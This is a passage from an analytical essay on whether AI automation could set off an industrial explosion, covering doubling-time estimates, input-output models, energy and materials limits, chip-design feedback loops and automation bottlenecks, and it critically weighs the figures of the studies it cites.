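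The first stage needs little new hardware. Workers would carry phones or sensors so that an AI could watch and advise them as they worked, and the AI would also reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would raise physical output about tenfold, the product of three gains: workers would become twice as productive, firms would become three times as productive (roughly the lead top firms have now), and the number of manual workers would double as AI took over office jobs.

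Tenfold looks too high, partly because the gains overlap: top firms do better in part because they employ better workers. Manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide, so their number can't double, and extra workers produce little without extra machines. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, expects much less from better management in the third part of the series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). In a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output than the average plant from the same inputs. Binder thinks AI could close about a third of the gap between good and bad plants.

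### Two estimates of the first doubling

The second stage matters more because growth then compounds. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time in two ways, assuming today's machines and plenty of AI to run them.

The first method compares what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022 American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value, using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (The note has billions, but that must be an error, because the country's private productive capital totals about $27 trillion.) If all of that added value took the form of new factories and machines, manufacturers could duplicate their buildings and equipment in about two years. Better management by AI might make this two to four times faster, reducing the time to a year or less.

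This estimate leaves out the mines, railways and power stations that supply manufacturers, which would have to double too. It also doesn't count the machines that wear out each year. But new machines could start building others straight away, and that compounding alone would cut the doubling time from two years to about 17 months.

The second method estimates how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night could do three times as much, and Davidson and Hadshar double that because an AI would direct it with the skill of the best workers. The robot's work would be worth $240,000 a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months.

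They consider this too optimistic for two reasons. First, the price of a robot today includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, because the owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, the price of each year's robots would have to cover a whole new set of factories, and that part of the price would rise tenfold. Second, factories usually take one or two years to build, and doubling in five months would mean finishing them in weeks, at enormous expense.

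Both problems become manageable at a doubling time of about two years. A robot would earn $480,000 in that time, while the factory part of its price would rise only fivefold. Davidson and Hadshar then shorten the estimate to about a year, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's cost.

The $240,000 is the weakest number here. It is the value of a robot's work at today's wages, when workers are scarce and have enough tools and workplaces. The hundred-millionth robot's work would be worth much less if there were no factory for it to work in. Today's robots are also much slower than people.

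Davidson and Hadshar estimate in their main text that the first doubling would take around a year, but at the end of their appendix they say "a few years". The longer estimate seems to fit the evidence better. They point out that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was high, whereas the world's stock of robots last took six years to double.

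### A table of 402 industries

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) covers the supply chain that the first method leaves out. It uses input-output tables, the official accounts of what each industry buys from every other industry. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, to within a couple of percentage points. The latest detailed American tables describe 402 industries in 2017. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry owns.

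The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow if it reinvests everything. An economy with only two industries, factories and power stations, shows how this works. Suppose that both use the same kind of machine, and that:

- a machine in a factory makes two new machines a year and uses three units of power;
- a machine in a power station supplies two units of power;
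- a tenth of all machines wear out each year.

Each factory machine then needs one and a half power machines, so the best split of 100 machines is 40 in factories and 60 in power stations. The 40 factory machines make 80 new machines a year and 10 of the 100 wear out, so the stock grows at 70% a year. Since new machines start work at once, growth compounds continuously, and the doubling time is 0.69 ÷ 0.70, or about a year. Any other split gives slower growth. With 50 machines in each industry, for example, there is only enough power for 33 factory machines, which make 67 new ones.

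With hundreds of industries, the calculation becomes a matrix equation:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of each industry. Ax is what the industries use up in production, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gBx is the new equipment they need to grow at the rate g. A computer finds the value of g at which every industry can grow at the same rate. Binder adds two industries, one that makes robots and one that supplies them with computing.

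*The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that a fully automated economy using 2017 methods could double roughly every year. Its first part shows how this result changes with added complications. Each row of the table includes everything in the rows above it.

| What the calculation includes | Doubling time, plants run as now | Doubling time, plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free robots and AI | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
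| Robots at $30,000 each, plus computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Construction delays | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Some output goes to people | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Binder's essay also estimates that an economy that reinvested only half of its output would double every 20 months. In a separate estimate, one that gave up fossil fuels would, at today's costs, take closer to two years than one to double. The series models a grid of solar panels with four hours of battery storage. Binder agrees in the comments that four hours is not enough, and more batteries would slow growth further.

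The essay understates how much the price of robots matters. It says that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computing would not significantly affect growth, but in the series such a rise lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years. That is a large difference, although growth would still be explosive by any normal standard.

Binder's allowance for delays is also generous to his conclusion. He assumes that the money spent on a building is tied up for six months on average, and the third part of the series leaves out permits and order queues altogether. In reality, gas turbines take about five years to arrive and many grid connections take longer. The two-industry example gives an idea of how much this could matter. If every new machine starts work only after a delay, the growth rate g must satisfy:

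g = 0.8 × e^(−g × delay) − 0.1

A six-month delay lengthens the doubling time from one year to 1.3 years, a two-year delay to 2.2 years, and a five-year delay to 3.5 years. So even if the present queues never got shorter, an automated economy could in principle grow far faster than today's, which takes decades to double.

### Why the first doubling is slower

These doubling times apply only once the economy has Binder's fastest-growing mix of industries. To reach it, machinery would have to rise from about 1% of American output to 17%, and construction from 5% to 20%.

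Suppose the two-industry economy starts with 100 machines, 75 of which produce consumer goods, and people want to keep those goods. Only ten machines make new machines, and the other 15 power them. Together, these 25 produce 20 machines a year, half of which replace worn-out ones. The first doubling then takes three years, and the second about a year and a half.

Binder's full model, in the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, has the same pattern. He measures the economy by its energy output, because everything needs energy and power stations are slow to expand. In his model, energy output takes 2.4 to 4.3 years to double, or about four to five with realistic delays and saving, and the next doubling takes roughly half as long. Scrapping unneeded buildings for their materials hardly speeds up growth, because most existing capital either serves people's needs or, like housing, is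 little use for making machines.

The model also assumes that capable robots and AI already exist and that investors act on this at once, so any years spent making robots reliable would add to the time it predicts.

### Growth without new science

Binder holds technology fixed apart from the automation itself, so growth comes from building more of the same machines and requires no new theorem, material or drug. If he is right, an industrial explosion needs AI research to produce systems that can do people's jobs, which is only part of step 1. It could then skip step 2, because AI would not first have to speed up mathematics and then the physical sciences.

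The economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek reviewed growth models in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023) and found that automating production alone can permanently raise the growth rate, even if technology stops improving. In an ordinary economy, each extra machine adds less output than the last because there are only so many workers to use them. That limit disappears if machines can replace the workers. Automating research as well can make the growth rate keep rising.

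If robot labour were cheap, old production methods might even be better than new ones. American industry has spent decades replacing workers with expensive equipment, which makes sense when wages are high. With cheap robots, a 1947 steel mill with 50 workers and simple machinery could be a better investment than a modern one with five workers and far more machinery. By combining methods from several decades with cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and other changes, Binder gets doubling times of four to eight months. This estimate is much more speculative than his one-year figure, partly because it assumes that cheap, flimsy machines would work well enough.

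The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* predicts an intelligence explosion but far less economic growth than models of explosive growth do. It traces their forecasts to the "AK" growth model, in which output rises in proportion to capital alone. Binder's tables are far more detailed, but in them, too, twice as many machines always produce twice as much. That can't hold forever on a planet with limited land and ore, but it might hold for several doublings, which would be enough for an industrial explosion.

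### Can an AI that does desk work also do manual work?

Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because some remote jobs require spatial reasoning and quick reactions. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with simple split hooks. If a person can do skilled work through a crude machine, the lack of better robot hands can't be the main obstacle.

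The argument is nearly true by definition, because controlling a robot from a distance is itself a remote job, but this makes its premise very demanding. An AI might replace programmers, lawyers and accountants years before it could control a robot arm as well as a trained operator. Current models support this worry, because they do excellent work at a computer but still struggle with simulated tasks that need a robot's hands. Remote-controlled arms are also weaker evidence of speed than of skill, since they are worth using where people can't safely go even if they are much slower than human hands.

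Binder thinks automation does not have to be complete. He estimates that output could grow 20-fold even if people kept one task in 20. But the other 19 tasks include most work on building sites, where robots still struggle with anything unfamiliar.

### What a table in dollars can miss

An input-output table measures how much industries spend on an input but doesn't show how hard it is to make more of it. Advanced chips are the most worrying case. Commenters on *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that chip production might be the main bottleneck because it is complicated and has long lead times, especially for the machines that print the smallest circuits. Binder replied that chips make up only a small part of the capital required, so an economy could compensate by investing more in them. He admitted that he had not looked at this in detail and that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a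 larger industry.

His reply works if money can buy faster expansion. It is weaker if only a few companies know how to make an essential machine, though that knowledge might spread quickly in a world with very capable AI. The same question applies on a smaller scale to the precision gears in robot joints.

Leontief's successful steel prediction is encouraging, but it isn't a close test of Binder's method. Leontief predicted five years of fairly ordinary growth, whereas Binder's calculation involves a machinery industry whose share of the economy becomes 16 times as large. On the other hand, the calculation doesn't account for industries changing their methods to get around shortages.

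### Ore, oil and heat

Mining is about 1% of economic output, so it could become much more expensive without greatly slowing growth. Iron and aluminium are plentiful. Copper is the hardest major metal to supply, because miners have used up many of the richest deposits. Typical ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% now. Binder estimates that an economy ten times the present size would need ore with about 0.15%. Below about 0.1%, copper atoms are locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, though the wires have to be thicker.

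Oil would run short much sooner. Binder calculates that building an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal would last far longer, but burning that much of it would be catastrophic for the climate.

Sunlight and heat set firmer limits. The world uses about 18 terawatts of energy. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates in its fourth part that solar panels covering all the land on Earth would supply about 6,000 terawatts, which allows for only eight doublings. Nuclear power avoids the need for land, but nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. After six doublings, energy use would release about 2.3 watts of heat for every square metre of the Earth's surface, which is more than half the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Two more doublings of energy use would quadruple that heat.

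Growth on Earth would therefore have to level off after perhaps six to eight doublings in energy use, unless industry became much more efficient or moved into space. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes the usual result as an S-shaped curve, in which self-copying machines multiply exponentially at first and then slow down as they approach the limit of what their environment can support. This ceiling limits the final size of an industrial explosion more than its early speed, and six doublings would still make industry 64 times as large. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's output, without counting the new goods and services that cheap production would make possible.

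### Would each doubling be faster than the last?

Products usually get cheaper as an industry makes more of them, a pattern called an experience curve. Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates of how many times production must double before costs halve. The estimates are about three doublings for the economy as a whole, 1 to 2.5 for hardware industries and 2 to 10 for energy. An investment firm estimates one doubling for robots but does not share its raw data. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before the growth rate doubled.

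Suppose that the industry's first doubling takes a year and the pace doubles after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the two after that take six months. Eight doublings then take five years, instead of the eight they would take at a constant pace. If the pace doubled only after every five doublings, they would take six and a half years.

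Davidson and Hadshar extrapolate much further. They start from fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots and calculate that the Earth could power 100 trillion. By the time the number of robots reaches that limit, it doubles every few hours in their middle estimate and in less than a second in their most aggressive one. A doubling time of less than a second is absurd, which suggests that the curves are unreliable over such a range.

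They also count experience with robots, but most of the economy is other things. Robots make up only 1.4% of output in Binder's fastest-growing mix. Companies have been building power stations and steel mills for over a century, so these would get cheaper much more slowly. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that a slower experience curve for factories or infrastructure could hold back the whole process.

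### Fruit flies, rats and plastic solar panels

Davidson and Hadshar estimate a maximum speed by looking at how fast populations of living things double. Some bacteria double within hours, but they may be too simple to build an economy. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double in days. Rats, the more cautious comparison, can double in about six weeks. They infer that robot populations might eventually double in days or weeks.

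The examples show that complicated things with brains can multiply quickly. But flies and rats eat food that other organisms have already made, whereas an industry has to start from rock, air and sunlight. An industry also has to produce thousands of different goods, some at very high temperatures, while rats only produce more rats. On the other hand, an industry could grow faster than the comparison suggests, since rats did not evolve to multiply as fast as physics allows.

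Binder's calculation for solar power is more informative because it starts from raw materials. Today's large silicon installations take about a year to generate the energy used to make them. He describes a panel made of thin plastic film, designed to last one year instead of 25. With batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines included, the system would take about ten days to generate the energy used to make it. When he also includes the factories that make the system and the delays in building them, he calculates a shortest doubling time of 16 days.

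But this applies only to power supply, and it relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale. Chips, robots and vehicles have much longer supply chains, and Binder says they could hold growth back more. In his model of today's technology, free energy would raise the maximum growth rate by only about a third, because machine tools and steel would then become the limit.

### The dispute over molecular machines

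In Davidson and Hadshar's third stage, machines would put individual atoms or molecules exactly where a design requires. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* calls this atomically precise manufacturing. The stage relies on small things generally being quicker to build, partly because a small object has more surface for its volume and so can take in materials faster.

The engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea of molecular manufacturing in the 1980s. The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley objected that a machine's "fingers", being made of atoms themselves, would be too fat to handle single atoms, and that atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that his proposal did not need such fingers, and that ribosomes, the parts of cells that build proteins, already assemble molecules to precise instructions. Ribosomes show that some kind of molecular manufacturing is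 possible, but not that anyone can build a general-purpose version that works with metals and ceramics as well as proteins.

Energy would also limit how fast molecular machines could multiply. Binder argues that if they had to store power overnight and send it across a country, their doubling time would still be weeks. If they did everything locally, he can't rule out a doubling time of several days.

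Making machines smaller might achieve some of the same speed. An engineer commenting on the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* had studied a machine shop that could copy itself in about a year. He estimated that building everything at a fifth of the size, running day and night, and using shorter-lived equipment would together cut this to about five weeks. Ovens and electric motors don't speed up in the same way when they shrink, and the small machines would still have to build full-sized ones. But shrinking machines doesn't require control over individual atoms, so it seems more likely to work than the third stage.

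### Would governments allow it?

A forum user who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". This is a fair description of the input-output model, which assumes automation and leaves out politics.

In a separate discussion of politics, Binder expects regulation to slow the process but not stop it, because a state that banned the robots would see its neighbours get rich. The military incentive is stronger still. If production doubled every year, a country that started two years before another would have four times its production. Even if the United States and China both refused to build the robots, they would have to stop every other country from building them.

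This argument is strongest if many countries could start on their own. At present very few could, because they would need advanced chips, and a handful of companies and governments control the supply. That makes a joint refusal easier to enforce than Binder suggests, at least at first. Enforcement would get harder as the knowledge spread, and the countries best placed to enforce a ban would also have the most to gain from breaking it.

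Limited demand could also slow growth. People want only so many cars, and after a few doublings the economy would need other uses for its output. Arms races and huge public projects could absorb almost any amount, but the pace of growth would then depend on what governments wanted to build.

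## Would physical growth feed back into better AI?

For step 4 to work, an economy that doubles every year has to turn some of that growth into compute, through either better chip designs or higher chip production. AI companies could then run more copies of their models, train larger ones, and run more experiments. The experiments matter because a shortage of compute for them may be what stops the software-only loop from sustaining itself.

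Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and training methods. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research and design at companies such as NVIDIA, which designs AI chips; TSMC, which manufactures them; and ASML, which makes the machines that print the circuits. In the chip production loop, robots build and run chip factories, along with the mines and transport that supply them.

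The table gives Forethought's very rough figures for the room for improvement, measured in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware.

| Loop | Main delay | Room before physical limits | Odds that this loop alone keeps progress accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | A trillion-fold | 50% |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and print new chips | A million-fold | 65% |
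| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 100,000-fold | 80% |

The software figure starts from a guess that the first AI to match top human experts will need 100,000 times as much computation to train as a person's brain uses in learning. Forethought then adds a further ten million-fold gain, with very wide uncertainty, for software that learns more efficiently than the brain. Together these multiply to a trillion-fold, though the essay's summary says ten trillion-fold. Chips could improve about 100-fold with current methods. Reaching the full million-fold would mean approaching Landauer's limit, the least energy an ordinary computer can use to erase one bit of information.

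Energy sets the limit on production. The International Energy Agency tracked 17 gigawatts of data centres. A hundred thousand times that would be 1,700 terawatts, which is more than 90 times the world's current energy use and roughly the level at which waste heat would start to limit growth.

### Where the odds come from

Forethought estimated r, the returns to research effort, separately for each loop, and explained its reasoning in a rough research note, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025).

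Past efficiency gains in software give values of r from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for problem-solving programs. Forethought raises the estimate because better AI can do new tasks as well as do old ones more efficiently, and lowers it because compute for experiments is limited. Its final estimate is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. That range extends well above and below the threshold, so odds of 50% seem reasonable.

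Forethought starts with an r of about 5 for chip technology, the only number in its estimate that comes from much data. The history of Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, gives a similar figure, since transistor counts doubled 20 times while research effort doubled just over four times. Forethought lowers r to 3 by assuming that thinking makes up 60% of the inputs to hardware research, then doubles it to 6 because better chips allow more capable models as well as more copies. Finally, it cuts r to 4 because ideas get harder to find, and slightly further because experts think current chipmaking methods are near their limits.

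The chip production estimate hardly uses data. If robots can do every job in the supply chain, twice as many robots can make twice as much, so r is about 1 unless raw materials run short. Any improvement in the robots raises r above 1. This loop gets the best odds, 80%, even though its r may be lower than that of chip technology, because the argument doesn't depend on a historical trend continuing. But the 80% applies only once robots can do all of this work, and is not an estimate of when that will happen.

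Forethought estimates a 75% chance that software and chip technology together would produce acceleration, and a 90% chance that all three loops together would. If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one would be strong enough to cause acceleration by itself would be 83% for the first two and 97% for all three. Forethought's estimates are lower because some problems would weaken several loops at once. For instance, extra intelligence might do little for any kind of research. None of these figures account for regulation or war.

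### A condition for the whole economy

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, put the loops into a model of the whole economy. Advances in one field help the others, as when better chips run more AI researchers, who then improve the software. Higher output also pays for more research and more chips. In the simplest version of the model, growth keeps accelerating if:

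fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1−α)βA) > 1

Each f is the share of tasks that AI has taken over from people in one part of the economy:

- fY is the share in producing goods and services.
- fS is the share in software research.
- fH is the share in hardware research.
- fA is the share in research on all other technology.

The three βs measure how quickly ideas get harder to find in software (βS), hardware (βH) and other technology (βA), as β does in Jones's equation. Owners of capital receive a share α of income, and workers receive the remaining 1−α.

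The terms add because the AI workforce can be treated as the product of three things, so their doublings add: the efficiency of the software, the performance of chips per dollar, and the money spent on chips. If this workforce doubles, the software improves by fS/βS doublings and the chips by fH/βH doublings. Output grows by fY doublings directly, and by another fA/((1−α)βA) through better general technology. (Dividing by 1−α accounts for the additional ordinary machinery that better technology pays for.) If spending on chips rises in line with output, the sum of these terms is the number of further workforce doublings that the first doubling causes. A sum above 1 therefore means the same for the economy as an r above 1 means for a single loop.

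Davidson and colleagues use βS = 1, βH = 0.2 and βA = 3.1, with a labour share of about 0.6. If AI does the same share f of the tasks everywhere, the four terms are f, f, 5f and 0.54f. Their sum is 7.54f, which exceeds 1 when f is just over 13%.

That is a surprisingly low figure. If AI did only software and hardware research, it would need 17% of the tasks in each, and for hardware research alone it would need 20%. Automating all of software research and nothing else gives a sum of exactly 1, so progress would neither speed up nor fade. (With an r for software of 1.2 to 1.9, the central estimates from Ho and Whitfill, software alone would be enough.)

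The effects start before the threshold. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write that automating 8% of tasks is enough to double the economy's long-run growth rate. They also write that automating a task in hardware research matters about ten times as much as automating one in the production of final goods. But the condition gives a ratio of five for those two, and a ratio of about ten only when hardware research is compared with general research.

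### The weight on Moore's law

Hardware research contributes 5 of the 7.54, so the low thresholds depend mostly on one historical trend. The table shows what happens if doubling hardware research produces fewer than five doublings of chip performance per dollar.

| Where AI does the work | Share needed with 5 doublings | With 2 doublings | With 1 doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 13% | 22% | 28% |
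| Software and hardware research | 17% | 33% | 50% |
| Hardware research only | 20% | 50% | 100% |

Even in the last column, AI would need to do less than a third of the economy's tasks, so the general result doesn't require Moore's law to continue at its old pace, though the claim that hardware research alone could cause an explosion does.

The hardware value of five doublings of performance for each doubling of research also can't last long. At that rate, a 2.5-fold increase in research effort would eventually bring the 100-fold improvement that Forethought expects from current chipmaking methods, and a 16-fold increase would bring the full million-fold improvement. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the AI population to grow by more than that in a year. So either ideas about chips will become much harder to find, or chips will reach their physical limits early in the explosion. A proponent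 could fairly answer that a million-fold improvement would be plenty.

### Six years or many decades

The condition determines whether growth accelerates, but it doesn't give a timeline. Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation in which AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks elsewhere. The condition's sum is 1.33 in that case, and output became infinite within six years. They also warn that an explosion could take many decades when the sum is only just above 1.

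The timing is very sensitive near the threshold. In the single-loop case where progress became ten times as fast in two years, raising β from 0.6 to 0.98 would make that speedup take 41 years, even though r would still be above 1.

The six-year result also depends on a high return to software research. If scarce compute for experiments lowered r for software to 0.6, which is within Ho and Whitfill's adjusted range, the sum in the simulated case would be 0.93, and growth would not explode at all.

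The condition also leaves out delays. Fully automated software research contributes exactly 1 to the sum, so everything above the threshold comes from better chips, more production and better general technology, which are the slow parts of the economy. If each chip factory takes two years to build, six years leave time for only three rounds of building. Ord's result about generation times also rules out a literal singularity unless the rounds keep getting shorter. The six-year figure makes more sense as an illustration of how strong the feedback could be than as a forecast.

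### What counts as an automated task?

Nobody knows the current values of the four shares. In the model, AI does a task completely, and more AI always gets more of the task done. An engineer who asks AI to draft a circuit and then corrects the draft has automated part of the work, but it's hard to say how much.

AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision. If we use this figure as a rough stand-in for the automated share of software research, AI would need to automate only about 11% of tasks in the rest of the economy to reach the threshold. But one company's measure of its own work is a poor guide to all software research, and the condition assumes that slow human tasks never hold back fast automated ones.

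### A chip in nine months

Hardware research has the largest weight in the model, so progress in chip design matters. The best real example is Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, which runs trained models. In Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*, the company's head of hardware, Richard Ho, says AI helped the team get from the first circuit code to tape-out, when a design goes to the factory, in nine months. The industry used to need 18 months to two years.

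This isn't a controlled comparison. The team avoided some difficult technologies, such as stacking parts of the chip in three dimensions. A revised version reportedly does up to 25% more work per watt than the first, which suggests that the first design had flaws. Ho also credits the talented engineers who guided the AI.

The chips first ran in May 2026. OpenAI expected a small deployment late in the year and a wider one in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*. If getting from tape-out to wide use takes a year, cutting the design stage from 21 months to nine would shorten the whole cycle from 33 months to 21, making it about 1.6 times as fast. Even instant design would leave that year of manufacturing and installation.

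Ho doubts that OpenAI will run such short design cycles back to back. New manufacturing technology won't be ready in time, and replacing a fleet of chips for a 2% improvement isn't worth the trouble. So the pace of chip design may soon depend on how quickly manufacturing improves.

AI has also improved the circuits themselves. OpenAI estimates that its models' suggestions cut the logic circuit area by about 13% in one of Jalapeño's main calculating units and 10% in another. A model also improved parts of an upcoming AMD processor by up to 14% on a combined measure of power, performance and area. OpenAI describes this as roughly a year of progress in under five months. But 14% is only about a fifth of a doubling, and Hardwareluxx's *KI optimiert KI-Chips* points out that the gains apply to individual blocks, so the whole chip won't be 14% faster.

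Circuit design, like mathematics, suits AI because software can check the results automatically. It can check that a rewritten circuit still behaves like the original and estimate how much smaller or faster it is. OpenAI also tested its models on two small processors. The models scored higher when they designed a processor from written requirements than when they improved an existing one, perhaps partly because a new design could leave out features that didn't raise the score.

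The start-up Architect Labs has gone furthest in handing chip design to AI. Two people specified a chip called Redwood, and the company says its AI did nearly all the rest of the design in under two weeks. But Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* notes that nobody has manufactured Redwood. The design runs only on a reprogrammable chip, and its claimed advantage over an NVIDIA product is a projection. People still decide the overall architecture of the chips that companies manufacture.

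Much of the progress behind Moore's law came from making transistors smaller, which takes optics, chemistry and a lot of trial and error in factories. So far, AI has helped most with arranging the circuits. Forethought defines chip technology as virtual work but concedes that hardware experiments have to happen in the physical world. The need for this physical work is a good reason to expect less from automated chip research than an r of 5 would imply.

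### Which discoveries would reach AI hardware?

Only some of the progress in steps 1 to 3 would improve AI hardware. In mathematics, a more efficient way to do the arithmetic inside a neural network could go into the next chip, and better proof methods could help engineers verify complicated designs. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, however, has no obvious use in AI hardware.

New materials for memory, cooling and chip packaging would be valuable, since memory and packaging are already in short supply. But a factory has to fit any new material into a long and delicate manufacturing process, and Forethought says that basic materials science sometimes takes a very long time to reach chips. GNoME's candidate lithium conductors might improve batteries for robots or solar power, which would help AI only indirectly, and new drugs would not improve chips.

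More energy would help where a lack of power leaves chips idle or data centres unbuilt. Where the grid connection is the problem, more efficient chips may be a faster solution. In OpenAI's own tests, its Jalapeño chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much AI work per watt as the systems it was compared with, according to Republic World's *'We Made a Chip, and It Is Fast'*. A data centre that switched from those systems could do that much more work without waiting years for a larger connection. AI-written code for selected parts of one model also ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast on Jalapeño as code by human experts, and companies can install new code immediately.

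Robots could build data centres and power lines, but chip production might still lag some years behind a general industrial boom, because ASML and its suppliers would also have to expand, and their work is among the hardest to automate.

Money is the most flexible link, because companies can spend it on chips however they earned it. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* predicts that AI will earn most of its revenue from tasks unrelated to research. An AI that handles insurance claims could help pay for the next generation of chips without making any discoveries.

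Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that this loop already works within individual companies, which earn more as their models improve and can then buy more chips. They also say the loop could fail if AI became excellent at improving algorithms, which are easy to test, without getting much better at the work customers pay for. Software would then improve quickly while revenue, and therefore chip purchases, grew much more slowly.

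### Growth that is already faster than an industrial explosion

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how strong the software loop is today. They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. For progress to accelerate without more compute or more people, each one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents arrived, based on how much AI companies say AI speeds up their engineers.

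On those figures, the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is getting stronger. More chips could make up the difference. The researchers don't calculate whether this would happen, partly because they expect the economic loops to be slower. A calculation would also require estimates of five more quantities, including how much extra output better AI brings.

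Even without robot factories, the world's stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to Davidson and colleagues. Binder's automated economy takes about a year to double, even assuming no construction delays and no output for people to consume. So if chip production grew only as fast as that economy, compute would grow more slowly than it does now.

The present boom can't continue indefinitely, because it relies on AI taking a rising share of the world's investment, electricity and factory capacity. An industrial explosion would let compute keep growing quickly after that share stopped rising. Forethought treats a thousandfold increase in effective compute as roughly one jump in ability like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If the number of chips doubled once a year, chips alone would take ten years to produce such a jump, compared with just under six at the present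 rate. For step 4 to bring years of AI progress in months, the number of chips would have to double much faster than Binder's one-year estimate, or most of the gain would have to come from better software and chip designs.

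## Can a few tasks that resist automation hold back the whole economy?

The simplest form of Davidson and colleagues' condition for explosive growth assumes that the tasks left to people never hold back the automated ones. Many economists doubt that assumption.

Jones (2026) gives an example from research in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Computers invert matrices extremely fast, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones concludes that growth will speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of such weak links, so the large gains will come late.

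Charles Jones, whose equation for research underlies the estimates of r, developed the argument with Christopher Tonetti, also an economist at Stanford. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) measures how much automation contributed to past growth, then uses the results to simulate the future.

### When some tasks become free

In their model, every task is essential, so more of one can only partly make up for too little of another. Suppose machines do one group of tasks and people do the rest. If the elasticity of substitution between the two groups is 0.5, total output Y depends on the machines' output M and the people's output H like this:

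1/Y = a/M + b/H

The constants a and b measure how important each group is. The two terms add up like the times for two stages of a journey. If the machines become infinitely productive, a/M falls to zero, but b/H stays the same and sets an upper limit on output.

The height of the ceiling depends on how much of the economy's income the machine tasks earned beforehand. In a competitive market, each group's share of the right-hand side equals its share of income. If the machine tasks earned a share s, removing their term leaves 1−s of the original total, so output rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (1−s). This is Amdahl's formula again, with shares of income instead of shares of time. For any elasticity σ below 1, the general formula is:

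gain = (1−s)^(σ/(σ−1))

The table shows how many times larger the economy becomes when machines do some of its work without limit.

| Work that becomes unlimited | Share of income | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Work that people can do remotely | 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half of the economy | 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| Nearly everything | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

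Unlimited free software would make the United States only 1 or 2% richer if the elasticity is 0.5 or less. The 33% for remote work is a rough guess. Workers receive about two thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of this pays for work at a computer.

The gains depend heavily on the elasticity, especially in the last row. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, partly because economists who measure how easily machines replace workers nearly always get a figure below 1. They also note that the share of American business income that goes to computers and related equipment has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If cheap computing could easily replace everything else, businesses would have spent a growing share of their money on it.

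This is good evidence that the elasticity has been below 1. But it comes from a period when computers could do only certain kinds of work, and the formula also assumes a fixed set of automated tasks. We can't use either to predict how quickly that set will grow.

### Asking a chatbot about the past

To measure how quickly it has grown, Jones and Tonetti needed to know which tasks machines had taken over, and when. No official statistics record this, so they considered hiring research assistants to search the literature, but instead used ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports.

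They first asked it to list 100 to 150 essential tasks in each industry, such as attaching tyres in a car plant. Each had to be a task people could do in principle and that the industry already did in 1950. They then asked what percentage of each task machines had taken over at various dates, and averaged the answers. For American private business as a whole, the average rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

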